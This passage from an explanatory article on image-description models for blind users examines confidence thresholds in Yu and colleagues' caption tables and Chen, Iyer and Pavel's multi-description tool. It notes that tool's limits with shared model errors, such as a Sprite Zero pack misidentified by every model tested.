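| One-dollar bill | Twenty-dollar bill | 0.40 | One-dollar bill | 0.35 |
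| Part of a label on a round container | Container of food | 0.46 | Bottle | 0.25 |
| Washing-up liquid | Green tea | 0.48 | Can of soda | 0.31 |

Yu and colleagues describe the older model as highly confident about the twenty-dollar bill, and suggest that this mistake could have worse consequences than the new model's wrong colour for the rug underneath. Yet the older model's score for the bill was 0.40, the lowest of its four scores. Its highest score was for identifying washing-up liquid as tea, which is probably the most dangerous mistake in the table.

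The new model was less confident about the washing-up liquid, which Yu and colleagues present as its main advantage. But it gave an even lower score to a harmless error, calling a container a bottle. A threshold of 0.30 would flag the bottle caption and miss the soda caption. A threshold of 0.33 would flag both and pass the two good captions, but no one could reliably choose that threshold from four hand-picked examples. Yu and colleagues would have people who know how the system will be used choose the threshold after a risk analysis. Those people would need to make the same comparison on hundreds of graded errors.

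### Several descriptions instead of one

Many blind people already check a description by running the same photograph through several apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that does this automatically. It collects three descriptions from each of three models and shows where the descriptions agree and disagree. It can also merge them into one description, with phrases such as "a marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%) top". Each percentage is a confidence score for that detail, based on repeated sampling.

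Fifteen blind and low-vision people used the tool on nine photographs chosen to be difficult or ambiguous. For each photograph, they had up to four minutes to point out claims that seemed unreliable.

| What participants received | Claims flagged per photograph | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Merged description and summary of differences | 2.62 | 3.93 |

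Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. Part of that increase must come from the material, since nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. But most flags were justified in both cases, 18 of 23 with one description and 91 of 104 with the merged version, excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments. Of the 15 participants, 14 also said they preferred seeing the differences.

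Chen and colleagues didn't grade the claims by harm, so their study doesn't show whether people found more of the dangerous mistakes. One sample summary lists a disagreement over whether a piece of furniture is a bed or an armchair, followed by one about whether the wall decorations match. A disagreement over whether the dose on a medicine label is 6 mg or 8 mg could appear in the same list with no more prominence. Listing disagreements about medicines, allergens and hazards first would be a simple improvement, and it wouldn't require determining which description was right.

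The method also depends on the models making different mistakes. Inconsistency was the reason for 94% of the flags with the merged version, so participants would have had little reason to question a mistake that all the models shared. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, one photograph showed part of a pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name out of frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, and the other three models called it Pepsi. A blind shopper who learned that three of the four models agreed would probably have believed them.
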